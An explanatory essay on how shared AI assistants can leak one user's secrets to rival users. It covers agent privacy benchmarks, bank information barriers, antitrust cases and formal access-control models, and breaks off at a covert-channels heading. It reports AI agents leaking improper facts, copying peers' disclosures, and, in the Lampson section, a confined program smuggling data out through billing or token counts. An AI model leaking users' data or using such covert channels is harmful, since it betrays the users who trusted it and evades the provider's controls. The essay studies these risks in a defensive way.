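*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that several coworkers share. Each of its 265 scenarios involves a workplace decision, such as who should take on a job or whether a hospital should discharge a patient. Fixed rules determine the right answer from a few facts, and using any other fact is improper. The improper facts include distractors that look relevant, purely personal information, and private details attached to a useful fact. For example, a scheduler needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the employee has a medical appointment. Each fact also has a list of users who may see it.

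An assistant can therefore go wrong by using an improper fact or by letting any fact reach the wrong user. It can complete every task without doing either. Gupta and colleagues compared a single agent that could read everything with separate agents, one for each user, that had to ask each other for information they lacked. All the agents had strict instructions to protect privacy. The table gives the results for eight models when the separate agents talked to each other directly.

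| Model | One agent: improper facts used | One agent: correct decisions | Separate agents: improper facts used | Separate agents: hidden facts that reached a wrong user | Separate agents: correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 83.3% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 11.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% | 13.1% | 41.9% |
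| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 73.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 59.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 78.5% | 19.7% | 15.2% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 61.5% | 47.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.0% | 65.6% | 17.3% | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.0% | 65.6% | 24.8% | 17.1% | 47.0% |

The violation rates count a fact if it surfaced improperly in any of three runs. They include facts that an agent gathered for its own decision, so not every violation would have reached an outsider. Gupta and colleagues set the single agent's wrong-user rate at 100% by definition, because all the users deal with the same agent, so the table omits that figure.

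Averaged over the eight models, separating the agents cut the use of improper facts from 36.8% to 19.0%. But the separate agents gathered only 57% of the facts they needed, compared with 96% for the single agent, and the share of correct decisions fell from 72% to 53%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that partitioning reduced violations largely because the agents shared less information of any kind. This explanation fits Qwen3.6-27B well, since its use of improper facts fell by 41% and its gathering of needed ones by 53%. It fits Claude Fable 5.1 less well, since those figures fell by 72% and 32%. A better model may be able to work within a partition without losing as many of the facts it needs.

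In a third arrangement, the separate agents communicated through a coordinator. They did worse on average than agents in direct contact, using 26.4% of improper facts and getting 49% of decisions right. No arrangement was reliable. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest failure rate, with separate agents in direct contact, but even then 80% of runs either leaked something or missed a fact that the task required.

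Gupta and colleagues tested how memory affects leaks by giving agents private notes, a shared store that all of them could read and write, or both. With both, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the needed facts, depending on how strict their privacy instructions were, and improperly disclosed fewer facts in their messages. But hidden facts reached the wrong users much more often, with the rate rising from 15–28% without memory to 36–50% with both kinds. The agents no longer had to ask each other for information, because much of it was already in the memory. Violations also remained high when agents had only private notes or only the shared store.

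The results depended heavily on the kind of fact. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a single agent, it used only 0.2% of the purely personal facts, but 36% of the private details attached to useful facts and 43% of the distractors. This is a bad sign for the tender. A model that leaves a colleague's illness out of a staffing decision may still use B's price when advising A, because that price is directly relevant to A's bid.

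Leaks are less likely in these scenarios than in the tender in one respect, because the users are colleagues with the same goal and nobody probes for secrets as A might. But the agents also have good reason to pool what they know, which makes leaks more likely. In the tender, a sensibly designed product would never let one instance read the files of two rival bidders.

### Build-up, computer use and peer pressure

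Each PiSAs scenario covers a single task. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) examined how leaks accumulate over many tasks. It used ten invented people, each with about 147 remembered facts, and had models write messages on their behalf to recipients such as landlords, employers and loan officers. After one task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts that it should have withheld from some recipient. After 40 tasks, it had revealed 9.6%. Running each task five times raised this to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts in response to identical prompts.

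This measure counts a fact as leaked once it has appeared anywhere it shouldn't, so it can only rise with use. That is reasonable for secrets, since a single disclosure exposes them. The exact rates are less certain. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that many of the memories make sense only alongside others, and that much of the released data is unlabeled, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The models are also more than a year old, and each had only one person's memories to protect.

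Agents that operate a computer have more to disclose, because they can read a user's messages, calendar and to-do list during a single task. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 of them on 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contains personal items. Twelve leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. These rates are weak evidence of how often agents leak in ordinary use, because a search program had selected scenarios in which other models completed the task and leaked.

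Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it should have in 97% of scenarios and leaked in 98%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything it should have in 81% and leaked in 14%. Among the tasks that agents attempted, three simple interventions reduced leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points and also made the agents more useful. So discretion doesn't always make an agent less useful, though the PiSAs results might suggest it does. This holds at least when an agent has one user and the improper items are fairly easy to tell apart.

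Other agents can also affect what an agent discloses. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and ran 2,533 agents on it for 25 simulated days. Each agent had an invented owner with private details of health, money, work and so on. Agents were several times more likely to disclose something sensitive after seeing a peer do so (eight times according to the paper's summary, 5.1 times according to its introduction). Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced leakage, but it stayed above 37.8%.

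Some of this effect may come from the subject of the conversation, since a thread about illness will attract several disclosures whether or not the agents influence each other. Disclosure rates did vary about tenfold between communities. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the network and added posts that encouraged disclosure, which better isolates the effect of what an agent reads. In a many-user assistant, one instance disclosing private information in a shared workspace could make other instances more likely to do the same.

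### Why a model's judgement gives no guarantee

Models will probably get better at all of these tests, but a norm that depends on a model's judgement will sometimes fail, and a many-user assistant makes a very large number of judgements. If the chance of a leak in one session is *p*, the chance of at least one leak in *n* independent sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a shared memory holds B's price, and an instance that can read it discloses it in one session out of a thousand, a leak is more likely than not after about 700 sessions. Sessions aren't fully independent, because every instance runs on the same weights. A prompt that gets the price out of one instance will probably work on others, and a rival can keep trying until it finds one.

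Training can lower *p*. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the summary of a study that trained models to reason about whether each disclosure was proper. Training on only 700 invented examples substantially reduced improper disclosure without making the models worse at their tasks. But later training can raise *p*. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may volunteer remembered details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Customers would therefore have to recheck an assistant's discretion after every update.

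People don't always agree on the right answer either. Human reviewers matched the labels in the PiSAs scenarios 86.5% of the time on whether a fact was proper to use, and 80.6% on who was allowed to see it. A model can't reliably follow a norm that its users would dispute, so somebody with authority has to settle the norm first. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, which restricts access to patients' records but doesn't specify which nurse in a clinic may open a particular file.

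Thornton and colleagues therefore moved the access decision into ordinary software that checks each request before the model receives a document. With labels written by people, the software applied the clinic's policy correctly to all 2,520 combinations of requester and document. When models wrote the labels, they correctly judged how sensitive a document was in 78% to 86% of cases, but some models matched the list of who could read it only 23% of the time. Repeating the same labelling request five times changed between 13 and 124 access decisions, depending on the model and its settings.

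They also tested the models on 214 disclosures from court cases under HIPAA. The most accurate set-up was right 87.8% of the time, less than the 91% it would have scored by allowing every disclosure, and it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits.

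## Rules for firms that serve rival clients

Law firms and banks have long held the secrets of rival clients. They either turn one of the clients away or set up an information barrier, which uses rules and physical or technical separation to keep one client's secrets from staff who serve another. Neither approach relies on each employee to judge what to pass on. More recently, regulators have imposed similar duties on software companies and online platforms that collect data from rival businesses.

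### Lawyers

Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under these rules, a lawyer may not act for one client directly against another unless both give informed consent, and even with consent can't represent both sides of the same lawsuit. Competition alone isn't a conflict, so two rival builders can normally use one law firm for unrelated work, though probably not to prepare competing bids for the same contract.

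The protection continues after a client leaves. Supplier B's former lawyer needs B's consent to act for supplier A in a "substantially related" matter where the two suppliers' interests conflict. Matters are substantially related if a lawyer would normally have learned things in one that would help in the other. The lawyer is presumed to have learned them, so B doesn't have to prove what the lawyer actually learned, which could mean revealing the secret. Tristan Buckmaster has no such presumption to rely on in his dispute with OpenAI.

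One lawyer's conflict normally extends to the whole firm. The main exception is for a lawyer who brings the conflict from a previous job. The new firm may keep its client if it promptly screens the newcomer from the case, gives them no share of the fee and notifies the newcomer's former client, who can ask for written confirmation that the firm is maintaining the screen. Some states have stricter rules.

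English courts are sceptical of barriers that firms set up for a single job. In *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999), the accounting firm KPMG had helped Prince Jefri of Brunei with a lawsuit and learned a great deal about his finances. It then agreed to investigate the Brunei Investment Agency, which the prince had once chaired, and set up a barrier between the two teams. The House of Lords stopped the work. KPMG had to show there was no real risk of a leak, and Lord Millett thought that an effective barrier usually had to be an established part of the firm's structure.

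All of these rules let lawyers collect clients' secrets, which they need to give good advice, but restrict how lawyers disclose and use those secrets. A lawyer who hears that a client plans to buy several plots of land may not advise another client to buy one first. Courts can remove a firm from a case, and professional bodies can discipline its lawyers, usually after a client complains.

The rules don't directly bind an AI provider, which isn't a lawyer, but they bind law firms that use its assistant. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association warned that a tool that learns from its users could reveal one client's information to lawyers working for another, even if only one firm used the tool. It advised lawyers to get clients' informed consent before entering their information into such a tool. A law firm therefore has good reason to demand separation of client information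 in its contract with the provider. Someone who asks a chatbot directly for legal advice has no comparable protection.

### Barriers inside banks

A large bank can't easily turn away clients with competing interests, because almost any company may want a loan and almost any listed company's shares may be worth trading. It relies on barriers instead. Lending and trading staff typically work on separate floors and use separate computer systems. A restricted list names companies whose shares staff may not trade or recommend. Adding a company to that list can suggest that news is coming, so the compliance department also keeps a confidential watch list and looks for suspicious trades in the companies on it. If someone on the trading side needs to know a secret, compliance approves and records the "wall-crossing", and that person stops trading the company's shares until the news is public. The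 computer scientists David Brewer and Michael Nash later turned such barriers into a formal rule for software.

The law gives banks a strong incentive to have information barriers. *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023) explains that the EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids trading on inside information, meaning unpublished information that would significantly affect a security's price. But a bank whose loan officers hold such information may still trade the borrower's shares if effective internal arrangements keep the information from its traders. The United States goes further by removing an opportunity to misuse the information. Its Volcker Rule, adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, bans banks with insured deposits from trading on their own account, except for market-making.

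### Whether the barriers hold

Researchers can't observe information crossing a barrier, so they look for suspiciously successful trades. In *Information flows within financial conglomerates* (2008), Massa and Rehman studied mutual funds that belonged to the same financial groups as banks. After a bank made a loan, the funds in its group bought far more of the borrower's shares than unaffiliated funds did. These shares beat the funds' other holdings in the same industry, and shares with similar characteristics, by up to 1.6% a month. The pattern was strongest in funds located near the bank, and Massa and Rehman concluded that information was passing through informal channels such as personal acquaintances. Separate computer systems would do little to stop people from sharing information this way.

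Ivashina and Sun (2011), in *Institutional stock trading on loan market information*, had a better way to tell which investors had private information. They looked at investors, such as mutual funds and hedge funds, that held a company's loans and also traded shares. A borrower that wants to change its interest rate typically needs every lender's agreement, so it explains its finances to all of them on a private call. In an earlier draft, Ivashina and Sun (2007) checked that the public learned this information only several days later, and took the lenders' names from regulatory filings.

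When investors who had taken part in a renegotiation then traded the borrower's shares, those trades outperformed other managers' trades, and their own trades in other shares, by about 5.4% annualized. The draft had put the advantage at 8.8%. It also compared the overall stock portfolios of investors that held loans with those of investors that didn't, and found no statistically significant difference. The evidence was much clearer once the researchers knew when an investor had received a specific piece of confidential information.

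By contrast, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, found little evidence that investment banks' clients profited from the banks' work on takeovers, share issues and loans. They tested this in several ways, using broker-level trading data from the United States for 1997 to 2002. They concluded that institutions are reluctant to use inside information in ways that could be traced.

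The most detailed later evidence comes from Germany, where banks may trade on their own account behind a barrier. In the July 2026 version of their study, Haselmann and colleagues matched the central bank's loan register with about 168 million trades that banks reported to BaFin, the financial regulator, from 2012 to 2017. They examined trading around 39,994 corporate events at 618 listed companies. They classed a bank as a company's "relationship bank" if it was the company's largest lender or provided at least a quarter of its loans.

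Random trades before and after an event would both be in the right direction 25% of the time. Across all events, the banks got both right 25.7% of the time. For relationship banks, the chance was 6.2 percentage points higher when the news was unscheduled and moved the share price by more than 2%. Before good unscheduled news, relationship banks bought only an extra 0.002% of the company's shares, which would be worth about €44,000 at the sample's average company value. But over a quarter, trading in a borrower's shares earned roughly €400,000 more than trading in other shares. The average relationship bank had 11 such borrowers, so the total would be about €4.4 million a quarter.

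Two further tests make it unlikely that the banks simply understood their borrowers' industries better. The advantage disappeared when the lending relationship ended, although expertise would have lasted longer. Also, when a borrower and a company that the bank didn't lend to made a joint announcement, such as a takeover, the bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the other company's shares in the right direction. It showed no such skill around the other company's news when the borrower wasn't involved. A restricted list that contained only borrowers would miss these trades.

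Relationship banks also showed signs of concealing their trading. They built up their positions through many small trades, and the pattern vanished for news that moved prices by more than 10%. Nearly all the insider-trading prosecutions that BaFin disclosed in those years involved price moves above that level.

Griffin and colleagues had argued that their trade-level data cast doubt on earlier studies, which typically relied on quarterly reports of shareholdings. Haselmann and colleagues also used trade-level data but still found informed trading, so data quality can't be the whole explanation. Griffin and colleagues looked mainly at whether clients traded on banks' secrets, while Haselmann and colleagues studied banks' own trades. A bank that tips off a client takes a legal risk while the client makes the profit, but the bank keeps the profit from its own trades. The countries and periods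 also differ, and German companies traditionally have close ties to their main lenders. Small, scattered trades are also consistent with a reluctance to leave traces. If AI companies face similar incentives, a provider may be more likely to secretly use its users' information itself than to sell it to a favoured customer.

Stronger rules may help. Swedroe's *Conflicts Of Interest In Banks* describes research by Ferreira, Matos and Pires, who found that funds whose managers belong to banking groups tend to underperform, but less so in the United States, where barriers are compulsory. They found no link there between a fund's performance and its conflicts with the group's lending business. But this research concerns a different harm, in which a fund's investors lose money because its managers favour the bank's borrowers. German banks were also required to have barriers, and information apparently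 still reached their traders.

One way information may cross the wall between a bank's lenders and traders is through risk management. EU and German rules require a bank to assess its risks centrally, so the unit responsible "sits above the wall" and sees both loans and trades. Suppose the traders have bet against a borrower and the loan officers learn that good news is coming. The risk managers can't tell the traders, but they may lower the limit on the position, and the traders can infer why. Haselmann and colleagues found that banks were more likely to close losing positions before surprise announcements by their borrowers, though a direct tip could also explain this.

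An AI provider has a similar unit if its staff monitor all accounts for abuse. They need a broad view to catch an attacker who splits a task across several accounts, but their reactions can reveal what they have seen. For example, if the assistant suddenly stopped answering questions about one company's software, other customers might infer that somebody had found a flaw in it.

BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, held the trading records and the central bank held the loan records, and nobody had previously linked them for supervision. An AI provider would hold both its customers' secrets and the records of who had used them, but an outside supervisor would need access to both. EU insider-trading law could apply if the provider counted the hauliers' questions and then sold a truck maker's shares, or tipped off an investor who sold them. Whether US law would apply is less clear, because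 it depends more on whether the trader breached a duty. Neither EU nor US insider-trading law would stop the truck maker from using the count to cut production, since that isn't a trade in securities.

### RealPage

RealPage's rent-setting software is closer to a many-user assistant because it served competing customers directly. The US Department of Justice's case against the company was among the first to accuse firms of coordinating through software, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing case* (2025). RealPage settled in November 2025, and according to Fortune (2025) it paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, May 2026). The case against LivCor, one of the landlords, ended in a separate consent judgment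 (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, July 2026).

National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the main terms of the settlement, which sets different rules for running the software and training it. When the software recommends a rent, it may not use competitors' nonpublic, competitively sensitive information. RealPage may train its models on such information only once it is at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. The settlement also bars the company from surveying landlords for sensitive data to use in its pricing products and from discussing market trends with them based on nonpublic data.

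Similar terms would help control some flows of information between an assistant's users. The ban at the time of use would keep B's bid out of the advice A receives. A 12-month delay would make most bid prices harmless, since the buyer would have awarded the contract by then. It would protect a mathematician's unpublished method much less, because an idea can be just as valuable a year later. The geographic limit wouldn't help the hauliers if the slump affected the whole country.

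A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years. PRIA (2026), which summarises federal notices, reports that the government selects the monitor, can extend the term by up to 18 months, and can inspect the company and interview its employees. An AI provider's customers have much less access to the provider.

Lawyers disagree about how much the case changes. Albertson, Ensign and colleagues, in *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, suggest that the settlement's terms may indicate what the government will accept from other pricing software. Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* calls the federal case "much ado about nothing" for landlords and says they can mostly carry on as before. The judgment doesn't bind AI providers, and the antitrust law behind the case generally requires an agreement between firms. Two suppliers that use the same assistant without knowing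 it have made no such agreement. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that use competitors' data, but it too requires a conspiracy or coercion.

### Amazon and its sellers

Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and competes with them there. In 2020 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, reached the preliminary view that Amazon was feeding sellers' nonpublic data, including their orders and revenues, into the automated systems of its own retail business. Amazon could then focus on products that other sellers had already shown would sell.

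Amazon had an internal policy against using individual sellers' data to develop its own products. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2020 that employees had got around it by using "aggregated" reports on products with very few sellers. One report covered a car-trunk organiser for which a single company made almost all the sales, so the total effectively revealed that company's figures. Amazon said that such use would break its policy and opened an investigation. A rule that exempts aggregate data can offer very little protection when the data comes from only a few contributors.

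The commitments the Commission made binding on Amazon in December 2022 have no such exemption. Amazon may not use nonpublic data about independent sellers' activities in its competing retail business. The ban covers both individual and aggregate data, and use by both people and automated tools. Amazon may still collect the data, which it needs to run the marketplace. An independent trustee monitors compliance, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual turnover for a breach without proving that the original conduct was illegal. The data commitment lasts five years and applies only to Amazon in Europe. An AI provider that sold its own business services could make a similar promise. A trustee could check who had access to customers' sessions, but tracing what a model had learned from those sessions would be much harder.

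### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes some of these duties on all "gatekeepers", companies whose large platforms the Commission has designated. Article 5(2) requires a gatekeeper to get a person's consent before combining their personal data from a designated service with data from its other services, or using the data across those services. The article doesn't address combining many people's data within one service, as a provider would if it counted the hauliers' questions, and it doesn't cover a firm's bid prices unless they are also personal data.

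In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under this article for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying a subscription and letting Meta combine their data for personalised advertising. The Commission said users should also have had an equivalent option that used less of their data. In December 2025 Meta committed to offering an option with less personalised advertising from January 2026.

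Article 6(2) is closer to the problem of a shared assistant because it forbids a gatekeeper to use nonpublic data from its business users to compete with them. The ban covers aggregate data and anything the gatekeeper can infer from their activities, so it would apply to reports like the one on trunk organisers. The Commission's first two fines under the Act, on Meta and Apple, concerned other articles.

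The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and each gatekeeper must have a compliance unit independent of its business operations. But both articles apply only to services the Commission has designated. The Act's list of eligible services includes virtual assistants and cloud computing, but the first 22 services the Commission designated, in 2023, included neither. In November 2025 it began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, through which many businesses use AI models.

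Google is already a gatekeeper, so Article 5(2) restricts how it combines personal data from Search with data from its Gemini assistant, even without a separate designation for Gemini. Article 6(2) covers less, because the business data must come from a designated service or one that supports it. Even if Article 6(2) covered every assistant, a provider could still sell the hauliers' count to a truck maker, because the provider wouldn't be competing with the hauliers.

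Article 6(11) of the Act also requires Google to give rival search engines access to anonymised data on what people search for and which results they click. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must do this, including whether providers of AI chatbots qualify for access. Sharing the data reduces Google's advantage over its rivals, but more companies then hold information about Google's users, whose privacy depends on how well Google anonymises it.

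## How mandatory access control works

Under mandatory access control, the computer blocks a company from opening its customers' data, whereas contracts, fines and monitors restrain a company that can already read it. The US military needed something like this by the late 1960s, when single computers had begun to serve many people at once and some users were cleared for secrets that others weren't. A Defense Science Board task force took up the problem in 1967 and reported in 1970. MITRE, a US research organisation, produced the most influential set of rules in a series of reports that began with *Secure Computer Systems*, by Bell and LaPadula (1973).

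### The two Bell–LaPadula rules

The rules apply to subjects and objects. A subject is anything that acts, such as a person or a running program, and an object is anything that holds information, such as a file, a message or a screen. Each has a label with a secrecy level ℓ and a set of compartments C. One label "dominates" another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's:

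(ℓ₁, C₁) ≥ (ℓ₂, C₂) if ℓ₁ ≥ ℓ₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

Some labels can't be ranked against each other. For example, "secret, {A}" doesn't dominate "confidential, {B}", even though secret is the higher level, because it lacks compartment B.

Under the "simple security property", a subject may read an object only if the subject's label dominates the object's. This rule alone would let a program cleared for a secret file copy it into a public one. According to Rushby's *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (1986), Bell and LaPadula added the "*-property" (pronounced "star property") to prevent this. It allows a subject to write to an object only if the object's label dominates the subject's. Together, the two rules mean that programs may not read up or write down, so anything a program can write to has a label at least as high as everything the program can read.

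In the tender, suppose all the files have the same secrecy level, so only the compartments matter. The table shows what an instance may do under each label, where ∅ means no compartments.

| Instance's label | Files it may read | Files it may write to |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅ | ∅, {A}, {B}, {A, B} |
| {A} | ∅, {A} | {A}, {A, B} |
| {B} | ∅, {B} | {B}, {A, B} |
| {A, B} | ∅, {A}, {B}, {A, B} | {A, B} |

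An instance that has read both suppliers' files carries the label {A, B}. It can compare the two bids and work out that A should bid 89. But supplier A's screen has the label {A}, which doesn't include B, so the system blocks any reply to A. It blocks replies to B for the same reason. The instance can report only to someone cleared to read both suppliers' files.

These rules block the advice to bid 89 because of what the instance has read, and the system never examines what the reply says. A filter that looked for B's name or price might well let the advice through. A system can get this result by fixing the label at the start, so an instance labelled {A} can't open B's file at all. Or it can raise the label with each file the instance reads, so the instance can open B's file but can then no longer answer A.

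The same rules apply to the hauliers' questions. A program that counts questions from all 40 firms ends up with 40 compartments on its label, and so does its result, even if the result is a single number. The truck maker can't receive the result because it isn't cleared for all 40 compartments. In practice, probably only the provider's staff are.

A person's clearance sets the highest label they may use, but they can choose to work at a lower one. An account manager cleared for {A, B} could open a session at {A} to write to supplier A. The manager couldn't read B's files in that session, but would still remember anything they had read in them earlier. Sandhu (1992) points out in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* that a computer can't stop a person from leaking a secret by telephone. The write rule is meant to stop programs from leaking secrets without their users' knowledge. It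 can protect secrets better when the adviser is a program than when the adviser is a human consultant, provided that each new session starts without memories of the last.

### Label creep and trusted release

Labels gain compartments easily and don't lose them. Suppose 2% of the documents in a shared workspace carry compartment B. An instance that opens 20 documents at random has a 33% chance of picking up B, and one that opens 100 has an 87% chance. Anything an instance writes after picking up B also carries B, so the share of documents with that label grows, and later instances pick it up sooner. After a while, much of the workspace may be closed to people who could safely read it.

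Part of the problem is that a label records what a program has read, whether or not the program used it. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, included the Bell–LaPadula rules and required the label on a printout to list every compartment of the information in it and no others. A language model can draw on anything in its context for each word of an answer, so its output is hard to label this precisely, and the safe course is to assume that it used everything.

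The number of compartments is also a problem. The Orange Book suggested that systems support at least 16 levels and 64 compartments. An assistant with two million business customers would need two million compartments, and more if it had to separate teams within a firm.

Some information has to move to a less restricted level for ordinary business to continue. When the buyer opens the bids, its system combines information from A and B. The message "you have lost" depends on both prices, so under the strict rules the buyer couldn't send it to either supplier, and the tender could never finish. A trade association that wanted to publish the hauliers' count would have the same problem.

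Bell and LaPadula dealt with this by exempting "trusted subjects" from the write rule. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) called it "unnecessarily dangerous" to leave such programs unrestricted and wanted a precise policy for each. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) describes a narrower arrangement, in which information can move down only through one program, the "downgrader". In the tender, the downgrader might be able to send each supplier only the message "won" or "lost".

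Forcing all releases through one program makes them easier to check, but someone still has to decide what the program may release. A fixed list of two messages is easy to defend. If the downgrader is a language model that judges whether a draft gives away too much, B's protection again depends on a model's discretion, which has been unreliable in tests.

### The Brewer–Nash rule

Labels of this kind suit an army, where somebody decides in advance who may know what. In a consultancy, however, any analyst could work for any client until the first assignment creates a conflict. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the information barriers used by financial firms into a rule for such cases. UK Stock Exchange requirements for these barriers already had the force of law, and a firm that implemented them correctly had a defence against certain criminal charges.

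Brewer and Nash group files by company, and group competing companies into "conflict of interest classes". A subject may read file *r* only if, for every file *c* that it has already read,

company(*c*) = company(*r*) or class(*c*) ≠ class(*r*).

For example, a new analyst may open the files of either of two oil companies. Once the analyst has read one company's files, the system blocks access to the other's. The analyst can still open a bank's files, because banks don't compete with oil companies. A subject can therefore read the files of only one company in each class, whichever it reads first.

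This reading rule also needs a matching rule for writing. Suppose one instance works for supplier A and a bank, and another works for supplier B and the same bank. Both obey the reading rule, but if the first copies A's margins into the bank's file, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore let a subject write to a company's file only if it can't read any other company's confidential information.

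Sandhu objected that an analyst with two clients could then write nothing. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, also found the write rule very restrictive and proposed adding more walls to prevent indirect leaks. Sandhu proposed distinguishing the analyst from the programs the analyst runs. The analyst's label records every company whose files they have read, but each session runs under a fixed label that may cover only one of those companies. An analyst who works for A and the bank can therefore write to each in a separate session.

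Sandhu showed that the Bell–LaPadula model can express Brewer and Nash's policy. They had believed it couldn't, because its labels take no account of a subject's history. Sandhu's labels have one slot for each conflict class, and each slot holds the name of one company or nothing. Combining the information of two rivals would put two names in one slot, so the result gets a special label that no subject may hold. This is stricter than the ordinary {A, B} label, because a manager cleared for both clients could read information labeled {A, B}.

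The rule would help the hauliers much less. Brewer and Nash let "sanitised" information, which nobody can trace to a particular company, move freely through the system. They assume sanitising is possible and note that it requires enough data to hide the source. Amazon's report on car-trunk organisers would fail this test. But a count of 30 hauliers out of 40 would probably pass, so the provider could sell it to the truck maker.

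Someone must also decide which companies are in conflict. Brewer and Nash put each company in a single class of competitors, but parties that don't compete can also have conflicting interests, as the hauliers and a truck maker do, or the two sides in a divorce. The rule can handle such cases only if someone defines the classes by who could use the information against whom, and a large company may then belong to several.

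### What counts as the subject in an AI system

For a human analyst, the subject is clearly the person. Brewer and Nash warn against treating each combination of a user and a program as a separate subject, because a user could then read two rivals' files by opening them in different programs. For an AI adviser, the subject could be the instance, the instance with its stored memory, the model weights or the provider, and the choice determines what the rule blocks.

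Brewer and Nash also prove that a class of *n* competing companies needs at least *n* subjects if somebody is to work on each company's files. The last column of the table applies this result to the 40 hauliers.

| Subject | What the rule blocks | What it leaves open | Minimum needed for 40 rival hauliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | A session that reads two rivals' files | Saved memory, training, analysis by the provider | 40 sessions |
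| Instance and stored memory | Notes carried from one rival's session to another's | Training, analysis by the provider | 40 separate memories |
| Weights | A model that learns from two rivals | Analysis by the provider | 40 models, if each learns from its customer |
| Provider | One company that holds two rivals' secrets | Deals between providers | 40 providers |

A provider can easily treat each instance as a new subject, because it can start as many instances as it likes. Doing so is safe if an instance keeps nothing after its session, since the next one starts with no history. But if two instances share a memory, one can later use what the other has read, and treating them as separate subjects repeats the mistake that Brewer and Nash described. The freelance estimator who prices bids for both A and B from one account needs a separate assistant memory for each supplier, and under the original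 rule shouldn't be working for both at all.

A model's weights count as a subject with an access history only if they were trained on customers' data. A model trained only on public text can serve every haulier, because reading a file during a session doesn't change its weights. Once a provider trains the model on B's chats, every instance of the new model has in effect read B's file, so the strict rule would bar it from serving A. The provider can avoid this by excluding confidential chats from training or by sanitising them first, which takes more than removing names.

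If the provider is the subject, it must turn away a client's rivals, as a law firm does when two clients' interests conflict. This would be the most restrictive choice, but forty hauliers can't each have their own provider when two assistants receive most of the prompts. The most practical choice is probably to treat an instance and everything it can draw on from earlier sessions as one subject, and to keep customers' secrets out of the shared weights. This wouldn't restrict the provider's own staff and software, so they would need separate barriers.

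### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gives an early description of the risk from the provider. A customer wants to run a service, which is somebody else's program, on private data. Access rules can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but not from the data it needs to do its work. The confinement problem is preventing the service from passing that data to the service's owner.

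Lampson observed that a customer who gets wrong answers at least has the answers as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign. He noted that a service could leak the customer's data by remembering it until the service's owner next called, writing it to a file the owner could read, or sending it to the owner in a message. More subtly, the service could hide the data in its bill, in the pattern of files it opened and closed, or in the load it put on the machine.

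Lampson's first requirement is that a confined program must keep no memory between calls. An assistant that saves notes or learns from its sessions fails this requirement. He also required any program that a confined program calls to be either confined itself or trusted by the customer, having considered a ban on all such calls and found it impractical. For an AI agent, these programs include search engines, code tools and other agents. If an instance working for B puts B's price into a web search, the search company receives it.

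The operating system can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it. In Lampson's account, the service and the operating system are separate, so a trustworthy operating system can restrain an untrustworthy service. But an AI provider usually supplies the model and runs the software that is supposed to confine it. B can then be fairly well protected from A, and even from a misbehaving instance, but the provider decides how well B is protected from the provider itself.

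Even a provider that could not read customers' conversations would need to charge for them, and the bill could leak information. Lampson estimated that a restricted form of bill could still carry a few bits or tens of bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Many AI services charge by the token. If an instance can add up to 999 tokens to an answer without anyone noticing, it can send a message by choosing among 1,000 prices. Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine the bill from published terms, with the service free to refuse the job. A flat fee would also work.

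### Covert channels

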